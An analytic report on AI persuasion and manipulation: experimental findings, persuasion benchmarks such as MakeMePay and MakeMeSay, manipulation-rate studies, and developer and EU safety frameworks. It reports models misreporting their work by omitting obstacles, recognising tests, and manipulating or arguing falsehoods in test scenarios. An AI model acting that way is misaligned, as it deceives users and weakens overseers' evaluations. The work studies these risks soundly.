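Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion in "easy-mode". Participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trusted source and probably don't hold their views very strongly, while a real canvasser has to stop people from closing the door. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that the experimental effects are real but considers persuasiveness the easy part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder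 still. The second claim calls for some caution because the experiments find large shifts among people who start out opposed, but Simon's case rests mainly on the difficulty of getting attention.

Linch gives a more specific estimate, placing AI persuasion "somewhere between the median human level and median professional human level", although models beat professionals in experiments. The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes mass persuasion, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies, none of which a ten-minute chat about the minimum wage can test. Someone could therefore accept the results of the expert contest and still agree with Linch's ranking.

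The ranking also relies on how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world, which depends on models' opportunities to persuade people as well as their ability. But getting strangers to listen is a large part of a canvasser's job, and the experiments provided models with an audience. If models turn out to be bad at getting one themselves, they lack a skill that professionals have. Nobody has yet tested this by having humans and models both start from a list of phone numbers.

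The lack of visible effects should be interpreted cautiously, partly because moderate effects would be almost impossible to see. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved their support by 10 percentage points, all towards the same party, the result would shift by half a point. The polls in 2026 were off by 4 points. Election results can therefore rule out persuasion strong enough to swing the whole country, but not effects that decide close races.

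Adoption has also been slow. Campaigns had only begun to try chatbots by the autumn of 2026, and some used them mainly to find out what voters cared about. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report mostly used a model to write posts more cheaply, rather than hold long conversations with people. With so little serious use, there would be little evidence of persuasion even if the technology worked well.

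Linch also suspects that experiments understate what the models can do. OpenAI's contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the Zurich experiment, according to Linch, the same model ranked at the 98th percentile of real users. The gap may reflect better prompting and a willingness to lie. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the Zurich ranking was based on the deltas people awarded.

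The last reply concerns repeated contact with something people trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which AI systems shape nearly everything a person sees, including social media, and also influence that person's friends and allies. It argues that the truth probably wouldn't win out, because people have a poor record of accepting it when everyone they trust believes something else. Tadepalli deliberately considers only direct messages, so the two arguments don't really conflict.

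Kalla's experiment is the best evidence so far on repeated contact, and it counts against the idea that a biased assistant gradually persuades its users. But it lasted eight weeks and covered a single policy, which the chatbot couldn't bring up itself. An assistant would have many more chances to persuade people who have relied on it for years and who ask it every morning what to make of the news.

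## Which evaluations track persuasion and manipulation credibly?

Kalla's experiment used 3,160 people over eight weeks to test one custom-built chatbot on one policy. Developers release new models every few months, so they and academic researchers also rely on quicker tests, many of which involve no people. A quick test can track persuasion only if its scores rise when models get better at changing real people's minds, and few researchers have checked whether the scores do.

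### Asking people to rate arguments

OpenAI's rating test, the best known, draws on posts from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that the Zurich researchers used. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies by human users.
2. The model wrote its own replies to the posts.
3. Human raters read a post with either a human reply or an AI reply and graded the reply from 1 to 5.
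4. OpenAI compared the grades across 3,000 ratings.

The result is a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen reply by the model gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored between about 80% and 90%, below the 95% that OpenAI treated as clearly superhuman. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, gives the same range for o3-mini.

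The range of scores is too wide to show that persuasiveness has levelled off. If the grades of human and model replies follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 80% puts the model's average grade 1.2 standard deviations above the human average, and a score of 90% puts it 1.8 above. A model could therefore extend its lead over human writers by half and stay within the range.

The raters also aren't the people whose views the replies are meant to change. Someone who grades a reply to a post about whether guests should take off their shoes may not have an opinion that the reply could change.

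OpenAI also had people choose between political posts by two models. Against GPT-4o, o1 won 47.1% of comparisons in the o1 system card and 53.3% in the o3-mini system card. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in GPT-4o, since OpenAI used whichever version was in service at the time. The 47.1% is for an unfinished version of o1, because the finished version refused to write the posts.

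High ratings don't guarantee good arguments either. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), 13 people and nine versions of language models took part in 192 debates on UK politics. The debating platform tracked each side's commitments and picked a winner by formal rules. Separately, raters made 9,702 comparisons of how persuasive the debaters seemed. The nine model versions took the top nine places in the raters' ranking but ranked substantially lower in the formal one. This suggests that raters respond to things other than logic, but it doesn't prove that the models argued badly, because formal rules may penalise slips that ordinary listeners would forgive.

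### Persuading another AI

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person being persuaded. OpenAI has used two games with simulated persuadees. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100 and instructions to be rational about it. In MakeMeSay, a model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get GPT-4o to say it. The model wins if GPT-4o says the word first and then can't guess what the codeword was.

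The results depend heavily on the game and how it is scored. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations, the highest rate in the comparison. But deep research, OpenAI's model for long research tasks, collected the most money, 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only two or three dollars. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games and deep research won 24%, fewer than GPT-4o. A few months earlier, OpenAI had written that more intelligent models seemed to do better at this game.

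OpenAI dropped the ChangeMyView test in the same card. It said it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure.

In MakeMePay, the model being persuaded loses nothing by giving away imaginary money, so success on the test may be weak evidence of success with people. Simulated persuadees can also be far too agreeable. When Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted a test in which a model makes harmless requests, the simulated persuadee accepted almost every request until it was told to resist.

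### Using a model as the judge

A model can also grade the persuasive text directly, which is cheaper still. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark built from 1.57 million pairs of tweets. In a typical pair, the same company posted both tweets within 45 days and their content was similar, but one got more likes. Models had to predict which tweet did better or rewrite the weaker one, and a language model was one of the judges. Small models trained on these pairs outscored models 13 to 100 times their size. But people often like posts they already agree with, so the benchmark probably measures popularity more than persuasion.

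*SAD* (2026) describes a judge made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model on forum debates. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with the votes that arguments received on r/ChangeMyView. A version with less than a tenth of the parameters reached 0.64, so fairly simple features of a text may predict much of the voting. The votes come from readers in general, whereas a "delta" on r/ChangeMyView is awarded by the person whose view changed.

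### Counting attempts

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measure whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it would succeed. They instruct the model to argue for a position, including harmful ones, and a model judge rates each message from 0 to 100 for how much it attempts to persuade.

This kind of test is easy to repeat when a new model comes out. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time on indisputably harmful topics, continuing a downward trend at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to persuade 35% of the time.

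These figures measure safeguards rather than skill, and they apply only to similar topics and prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 is a close relative of Opus 4.5, yet it almost always argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. Its safeguards presumably treat a doubtful theory about the moon landing very differently from a call to violence.

### Nine tests, seven winners

If all these tests measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee and GPT-4o as the judge in tests that needed them.

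The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of models followed their general capability, as measured by one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions.

| Test | What the model has to do | What determines the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social issue | Persuadee's rating of the claim | 0.90 |
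| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Persuadee's stated intentions | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword | Codeword check and model judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | Model judge | 0.50 |
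| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the persuadee of a falsehood | Persuadee's answer to a question | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate with two other models | Change in their answers | Not calculated |

To compare the rankings, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho). It is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, the formula is:

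ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose three tests rank five models like this:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences between tests 1 and 2 add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, but the rankings are still similar. The squared differences between tests 1 and 3 add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. A buyer who wanted the least persuasive model would choose E based on test 1 but C based on test 3.

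The real tests agreed slightly less than that. Across the eight tests that gave consistent results (all but Mislead Debate), the mean correlation was 0.25, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.50. The highest correlation between two tests was 0.73. Seven different models came first across all nine tests.

Measurement noise explains little of the disagreement. The researchers estimated each test's reliability by comparing one half of its items with the other, and the eight reliable tests scored between 0.82 and 0.99. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.9, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.28. With the actual figures, the correction raises the mean correlation only to 0.29.

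Agreement was lowest among the frontier models, where it matters most. The mean correlation was 0.00 among the five frontier models and 0.35 among the ten models, most of them small, that the researchers ran on their own machines. The tests can distinguish the most persuasive frontier model from a 3-billion-parameter one, but that doesn't require a persuasion test. Five models are very few for a ranking, but nothing in these results suggests that the tests could identify the most persuasive model among them.

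### Refusals

Part of the disagreement comes from models that refuse some tasks and accept others. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. When they excluded refusals and empty replies, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the increase came from excluding Claude Fable 5.1's results on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, which Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B almost always refused.

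Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Someone who saw only the manipulation scores might therefore underestimate its ability to influence people.

Models can also decline without saying so. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to support. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs in which the model either refused or corrected the falsehood ranged from 12% to 84%, and this share largely determined the ranking.

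The researchers then counted only the paragraphs that argued for the falsehood. On this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, against a median of 63%, and the test's mean correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The 91% may overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, since a model that declines most of the time might comply mainly on the more believable falsehoods. Still, the original score made the most capable models look the least dangerous, when they may be the most persuasive once they comply.

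Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version of the model without its final safety training, as OpenAI did. In MakeMePay, that version of o3-mini got a payment in 79% of conversations, and the safeguards lowered the rate. For o1, the safeguards made no clear difference (27% with them and 24% without). Outside researchers usually can't make this comparison because they have access only to the released model.

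### General capability

Five of the eight reliable rankings clearly followed general capability. A more capable model may well be more persuasive, so this isn't a flaw in itself. But Subjective Opinion's ranking correlates at 0.90 with ordinary benchmarks, so the test adds little information beyond those benchmarks.

Two tests can also agree only because more capable models rank higher on both. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01 once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted. Across all eight tests, the same adjustment lowered the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

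Agreement was moderate among the tests of rational persuasion (0.56) but near zero among the three manipulation tests (0.03) and between those three and the rest (0.06). These results don't establish that manipulation is a separate skill, or several. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none was statistically significant after they allowed for the number of attempts. Most of the gap between the two groups also disappeared after they adjusted for either capability or refusals.

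### Six situations that invite manipulation

The nine tests mostly measure success. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) instead measures how often models manipulate, using 13,590 scenarios in six simulated environments. In one environment, the model sells a product that may have known defects and answers a buyer's factual questions. In another, it argues for a false claim before three AI jurors.

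Zaman and colleagues ranked six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it. The rankings from the first five environments had a mean correlation of 0.055 (the sixth environment was a later check on a different finding). The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in the sales conversations. The researchers conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate across tasks.

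That conclusion is a bit too strong for the evidence. With six models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so even the −0.54 between debates and sales could be chance. Some of the environments also don't clearly measure manipulation. One score depends on how little a model contributes to a shared pot, and another on how much it favours a candidate in private ratings before any discussion. A model can do either without misleading anyone, and there is no obvious reason why the model that contributes least should also be the most dishonest seller.

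Despite these objections, the results support a narrower conclusion, that a low manipulation rate in one environment is no basis for expecting a low rate in another. Penalties for lying made the most difference in bargaining, while product quality mattered most in sales, so a benchmark that offers models only good products to sell could miss most of the dishonesty. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the models recognised the scenarios as tests, which might change the models' behaviour.

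### Can models predict how people will respond?

To show that a test is right, researchers have to compare its scores with what happens to people, because tests can agree with each other and still be wrong. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, earlier checks found strong agreement with human judgements for tests that score arguments, but mixed results for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour. In their own check, GPT-4o picked the same argument as human judges 77% of the time.

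In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

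The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, which is well above chance, but the predictions were at best slightly more accurate than guessing the average change for everybody. That guess would have a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. The best predictor, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points, and the others ranged from about 21 to 22. Telling the models about each person's background and personality didn't consistently help.

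Errors about individuals didn't fully cancel out in the average. Without the personal details, GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 points and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it by 2.8. Those errors are about as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in compute in the 2025 political experiments. Llama's error was larger when the persuader had a harmful goal, so unlike a constant error, it would distort comparisons between persuaders with harmful and harmless goals.

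Tools for spotting manipulation did much worse. Shen and colleagues ran several on the same conversations, and most of the tools' scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The highest correlation was only 0.14, for a rating of overall persuasiveness from the benchmark behind the Benign Request test. Some of the movement was presumably random drift, which no tool could predict. But Akbulut and colleagues found a similarly weak link with Gemini.

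Simulating a persuadee is harder than what these predictors did, because the model must also write the person's side of the conversation. The results also depend on the persona it plays. Reduce Meat uses one persona that is easy to persuade and one that is hard, and the fifteen models ranked in somewhat opposite orders on the two (ρ = −0.30). Newer models may imitate people better than the four that Shen and colleagues tested, all now old. Until someone shows that they do, it is hard to interpret results like the Shanghai laboratory's, in which GPT-5.2 persuaded fewer simulated voters than a far smaller model.

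### How many people would it take?

Experiments on people avoid these problems but need large samples. Suppose a developer wants to detect an improvement of 1.59 percentage points over its previous model, the gain that went with ten times the compute in the first of the 2025 political studies. Suppose also that final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for first ratings. The sample-size formula from the discussion of personalisation then gives the number of people needed for each model:

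n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 20 / 1.59)² ≈ 2,500

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The 2 is there because both models' averages are uncertain. With a residual standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, about 1,400 people per model would be enough.

The required number rises with the inverse square of the difference:

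| True difference (pp) | People per model |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9,800 |
| 1.59 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 700 |
| 5 | 250 |

A study of 500 people could detect a sudden jump of 5 points, the kind of change that would worry people most. A steady rise is much harder to detect. If four successive releases each added 0.8 points, a study with 2,500 people per model would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting any single step. Comparing the fourth release with the model before the first would almost certainly reveal the total rise of 3.2 points.

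Developers should include the same older model in every experiment as a reference, along with the new model's immediate predecessor. An open model is a better long-term reference because anyone can keep a copy, whereas companies often retire commercial models. One reference can serve several new models at once, and an experiment with four new models and one old one would need about 12,500 people.

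Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a developer tested ten releases that were all exactly as persuasive as the reference, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result. A surprising result should lead to a second study before anyone acts on it.

A large company can afford this. If each participant cost $5, comparing two models would cost $25,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training them. But that covers only one kind of conversation, in one country, with one prompt. Akbulut and colleagues needed 10,101 people to test a single model on three subjects in three countries. Results can also depend heavily on the prompt, as they did for GPT-5 in the American experiments.

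### What each kind of test is good for

The table compares the main kinds of test as researchers usually run them.

| | Human belief change | Human ratings | Simulated persuadees | Model judges | Attempt tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human outcomes | Yes | Opinions of the text only | No | No | No |
| Repeatability across generations | Good with an old model included | Poor near the top of the scale | Good with a fixed persuadee | Good with a fixed judge | Good with fixed prompts and judge |
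| Treatment of refusals | Often mixed with weak persuasion | Sometimes left out | Often scored as zero | Often scored as zero | Measured directly |
| Elicitation | Few prompts, because each needs more people | Several prompts are practical | Many prompts are practical | Many prompts are practical | Measures willingness under the chosen prompt |
| Cost | High | Medium | Low | Very low | Low |
| Realism | Medium | Low | Low | Very low | Medium for requests to misuse a model |

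Only experiments on people can support claims about whether one model is more persuasive than another, and by how much. They are therefore the right basis for decisions that depend on a model's effect on people, such as whether a release crosses a developer's risk threshold.

Simulated persuadees are useful for exploration because a developer can try hundreds of prompts overnight, then test the few that seem to work best on people. Simulations can also reveal tactics that nobody thought to look for, like GPT-4.5's small requests, and they allow tests that would be unethical on people. A high score is a reason to run a human study, but a low score isn't a good reason to skip one, especially if the model refused the task or the simulated persuadee was a poor imitation of a person.

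Human ratings and model judges can help choose between drafts of a message, or check that a model can write a competent argument at all. Frontier models have been able to write competent arguments for some time, so these scores are little help in predicting whether the next model will be more persuasive.

Attempt tests are the best way to check a model's safeguards, and they are cheap enough to run on every release. They need no human participants, and they would have caught Gemini 3 Pro's greater willingness to argue for extreme positions. But a model can become more persuasive even as its attempt rate falls.

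## What do developers and regulators test for, and what would a result trigger?

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they test new models for and the steps they will take if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. For example, when OpenAI decided in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, its framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypting copies of the model, monitoring all work in which it used tools, and pausing any work that didn't comply. A persuasion result could once have blocked an OpenAI release, but the company has since removed that rule.

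### OpenAI drops persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical, and could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. A model rated medium for persuasion was roughly as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a magazine opinion piece, while one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

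OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced these categories with three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, so a rating one level higher would have blocked a release.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion didn't meet the new criteria. The framework now covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also said that it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations.

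The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. In the expert contest, most of the models' effect on opinion faded within months. But fraud victims rarely get their money back, and an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

In his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a research category, the framework's second tier, which covers risks that need more study. He accepts that persuasion needs a response from society but thinks OpenAI should still track it, and he rejects defending only against dangers that someone can spell out in advance. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

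Fortune also reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The complaint applies to persuasion, though Adler wasn't talking about it specifically, because testing a model only as released can miss persuasive gains from later changes. In the 2025 political experiments, using a reward model to choose replies made a small Llama model about as persuasive as an August 2024 GPT-4o.

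If OpenAI had kept the old scale, its current models would be awkward to grade. A group of models that included GPT-5.4 beat champion debaters in typed conversation, and that performance is hard to describe as "typical human writing". OpenAI could have argued, perhaps rightly, that a paid chat isn't a fair test, but it would have had to do so publicly before each release.

### Google adds a threshold

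Google took the opposite approach five months later. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the developer acts to reduce it. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, a model reaches this level if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations that Google has identified as high-stakes. This must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

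The framework leads from a test result to a decision roughly as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning" tests and weighs them alongside other evidence, such as expert opinion.
2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.
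3. If the model reaches the critical level, Google must develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
4. A governance body inside Google must accept that argument before the model's external release.

Google also recommends somewhat stronger protection against theft for a model that reaches the critical level, but nothing that would slow innovation much. It reasons that harm from manipulation would come relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI dropped the category altogether for similar reasons.

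The procedure leaves Google a lot of discretion. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google thinks it is still far from the critical level, the response can include raising the alert threshold. Google can also accept a risk partly because other companies already offer similar models. That makes sense for a single release, since a scammer who can't use Gemini could use another model. But if every developer reasons this way, persuasive models could become normal without anyone having judged them safe.

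Google also has a lower "tracked" level for biological and similar weapons, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that helped fraudsters steal a few million dollars more each year might never trigger the framework, though Google's ordinary product rules would still apply.

Google reported in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro, that the model had not reached the alert threshold for manipulation. A Google DeepMind representative had earlier told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that the new tests included studies with human participants. This is a strength, because tests without people agree poorly with one another. The company's rules require an assessment of each new frontier model, so Gemini 4 should have had one.

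### What would show that a model had crossed the line?

Google doesn't say how large a change in belief counts as "substantial", how much harm counts as "severe", or what score triggers an alert. In the human study by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind (2026) presented alongside the threshold, Gemini 3 Pro more than tripled the odds that people would switch to the investment fund it favoured when it was instructed to manipulate them. If Google's assessment relied on similar results, an effect of that size on an imaginary investment wasn't enough to reach the threshold.

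That is defensible, because the threshold is about harm and the study caused none. To get from one to the other, Google would need an estimate along these lines:

extra harm = people contacted × share who engage × increase in the share who comply × loss per person

In the Gemini finance studies, 62% of people staked a small bonus after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 52% of those who read one-sided cards. It is a very generous assumption that the same 10-point increase would hold in an investment scam, where people risk their savings. On that assumption, if a gang contacts a million people, 1% engage and each victim loses $5,000, the model would add 1,000 victims and $5 million in losses.

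This would be a serious crime, but far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Causing even $100 billion in losses would take 20,000 such campaigns, or 20 billion contacts, which is more than the world's population. If engagement and the loss per victim were each ten times higher, it would take 200 million contacts, which is at least possible.

The formula multiplies its first three numbers, so doubling the share of people who engage adds as much harm as doubling the model's persuasive effect. Developers' human studies measure only the effect, and only on people who agreed to take part. A credible claim that a model had crossed the threshold would also need evidence on how many strangers respond to it, how they behave when their own money is at stake, and how much more harmful the model is than the alternative. One-sided cards are a reasonable stand-in for a world without generative AI,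 but a human scammer working from a script would be a better one.

The formula also fails for harms where a single success could be severe, such as a model talking a general or central banker into a disastrous decision. We can learn very little about that risk from average effects on thousands of online participants, and nobody can ethically test it directly.

No developer appears to publish an estimate of this kind, or a number that would answer the question. Outsiders can read Google's human study and Google's conclusion, but they can't check whether the conclusion follows from the study.

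### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it recognised the risk from persuasion but had set no threshold for it because the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The company has since developed a more specific test of whether a model can run an influence operation by itself.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test that gives the model tools for using a simulated social media platform, where it has to cope with moderation and with opponents who push back. One of the two scenarios is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview and ran it on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had less training to refuse harmful requests. This avoids mistaking refusal for inability, an error that distorts many other tests.

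The test measures whether a model can plan and carry out a campaign, which matters because propaganda is usually limited by how many people it reaches. It can't measure how many real voters would stay at home as a result, because no voters take part.

Anthropic kept the test for Claude Mythos 5.1, and its system card again reports on a helpful-only version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also has a section on malicious influence campaigns. That section is under the safety of AI agents, separate from the tests for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which include biological threats and autonomy. So Anthropic tests for this ability, but the layout suggests that a high score wouldn't trigger the policy's strictest measures.

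Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic doesn't list persuasion among the reasons for the split, so ordinary users can presumably use whatever persuasive ability the model has, subject to its normal refusals.

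Anthropic also tests those refusals. For Claude Opus 5, the company introduced a set of longer conversations about election integrity, in which the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The test is a useful measure of propensity, but it doesn't measure efficacy.

xAI's August 2025 framework had a limit on lying instead. Its models had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. This is a loose limit, and it has little to do with how well the lies work on people. Meta's framework from February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, with no threshold for persuasion.

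### The latest OpenAI models

OpenAI does not assess persuasion under its framework for its newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the three categories that the framework tracks. Both versions of GPT-6.2 reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, and the larger version, Astra, also reached High for self-improvement. That assessment does not show whether GPT-6.2 is more persuasive than GPT-5.4.

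The card does test one kind of deception. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that both versions were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The GPT-6 Astra card also tested whether that model misled users about code or about a broken search tool. These tests check whether users can trust a model's account of what it did, which matters a great deal to people who delegate work to AI. But a model that reports honestly on its code could still be very good at selling a bad investment when told to.

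GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If this extends to tests of manipulation, a low rate of manipulative behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Studies that measure how well a model persuades people are less affected, at least when researchers instruct the model to persuade as well as it can, though it might still hold back.

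### Two European rules

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers who follow the code must always assess: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

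Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

| | Code of Practice | Article 5 |
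|---|---|---|
| Who it applies to | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign | Anyone who sells or uses an AI system in the EU |
| What it looks at | What a model could enable | What a particular system does to people |
| Scale | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Significant harm to one person can be enough |
| What it requires | Assess the risk, reduce it and report to regulators | Don't do it |
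| Penalty | None for breaking the code itself, though the Act's own duties still apply | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot that makes lonely users feel guilty until they put their savings into a worthless fund. This could break Article 5 even if the model is old and unremarkable. If a new model could run a million such conversations at once, its developer would have to consider that capability under the code before anyone misused the model.

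Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't ban persuasion in general. An openly partisan chatbot that sticks to accurate arguments would probably be legal, even if it moved opinion by ten points. A chatbot that misleads with true statements (paltering) is a harder case, because proving the offence requires showing that the technique was deceptive and that it caused significant harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In Europe, OpenAI therefore has to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. The code lets signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk, so it doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries, so a developer may have run a persuasion test that its system card doesn't mention.

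### The international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. It concluded that in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. It also reported that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely, and that this use may increase as models improve.

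The first part now looks a little cautious, because AI had a clear lead in typed conversation in the expert contest, which ended in May. The second part has proved more accurate. Campaigns and propagandists were using models more by the autumn, but there was still little sign of large effects on public opinion.

### Product rule or capability threshold?

The best argument for OpenAI's position is that the same persuasive ability can do good or harm. GPT-4o was about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories as it was at talking them into believing them. Few people want a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, but many would want one that can persuade a relative to see a doctor. Limiting the ability to persuade would prevent good uses as well as harmful ones, whereas product rules can forbid political manipulation and fraud while allowing other uses. GPT-5.2 refused to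 promote most conspiracy theories, which is evidence that such rules can work.

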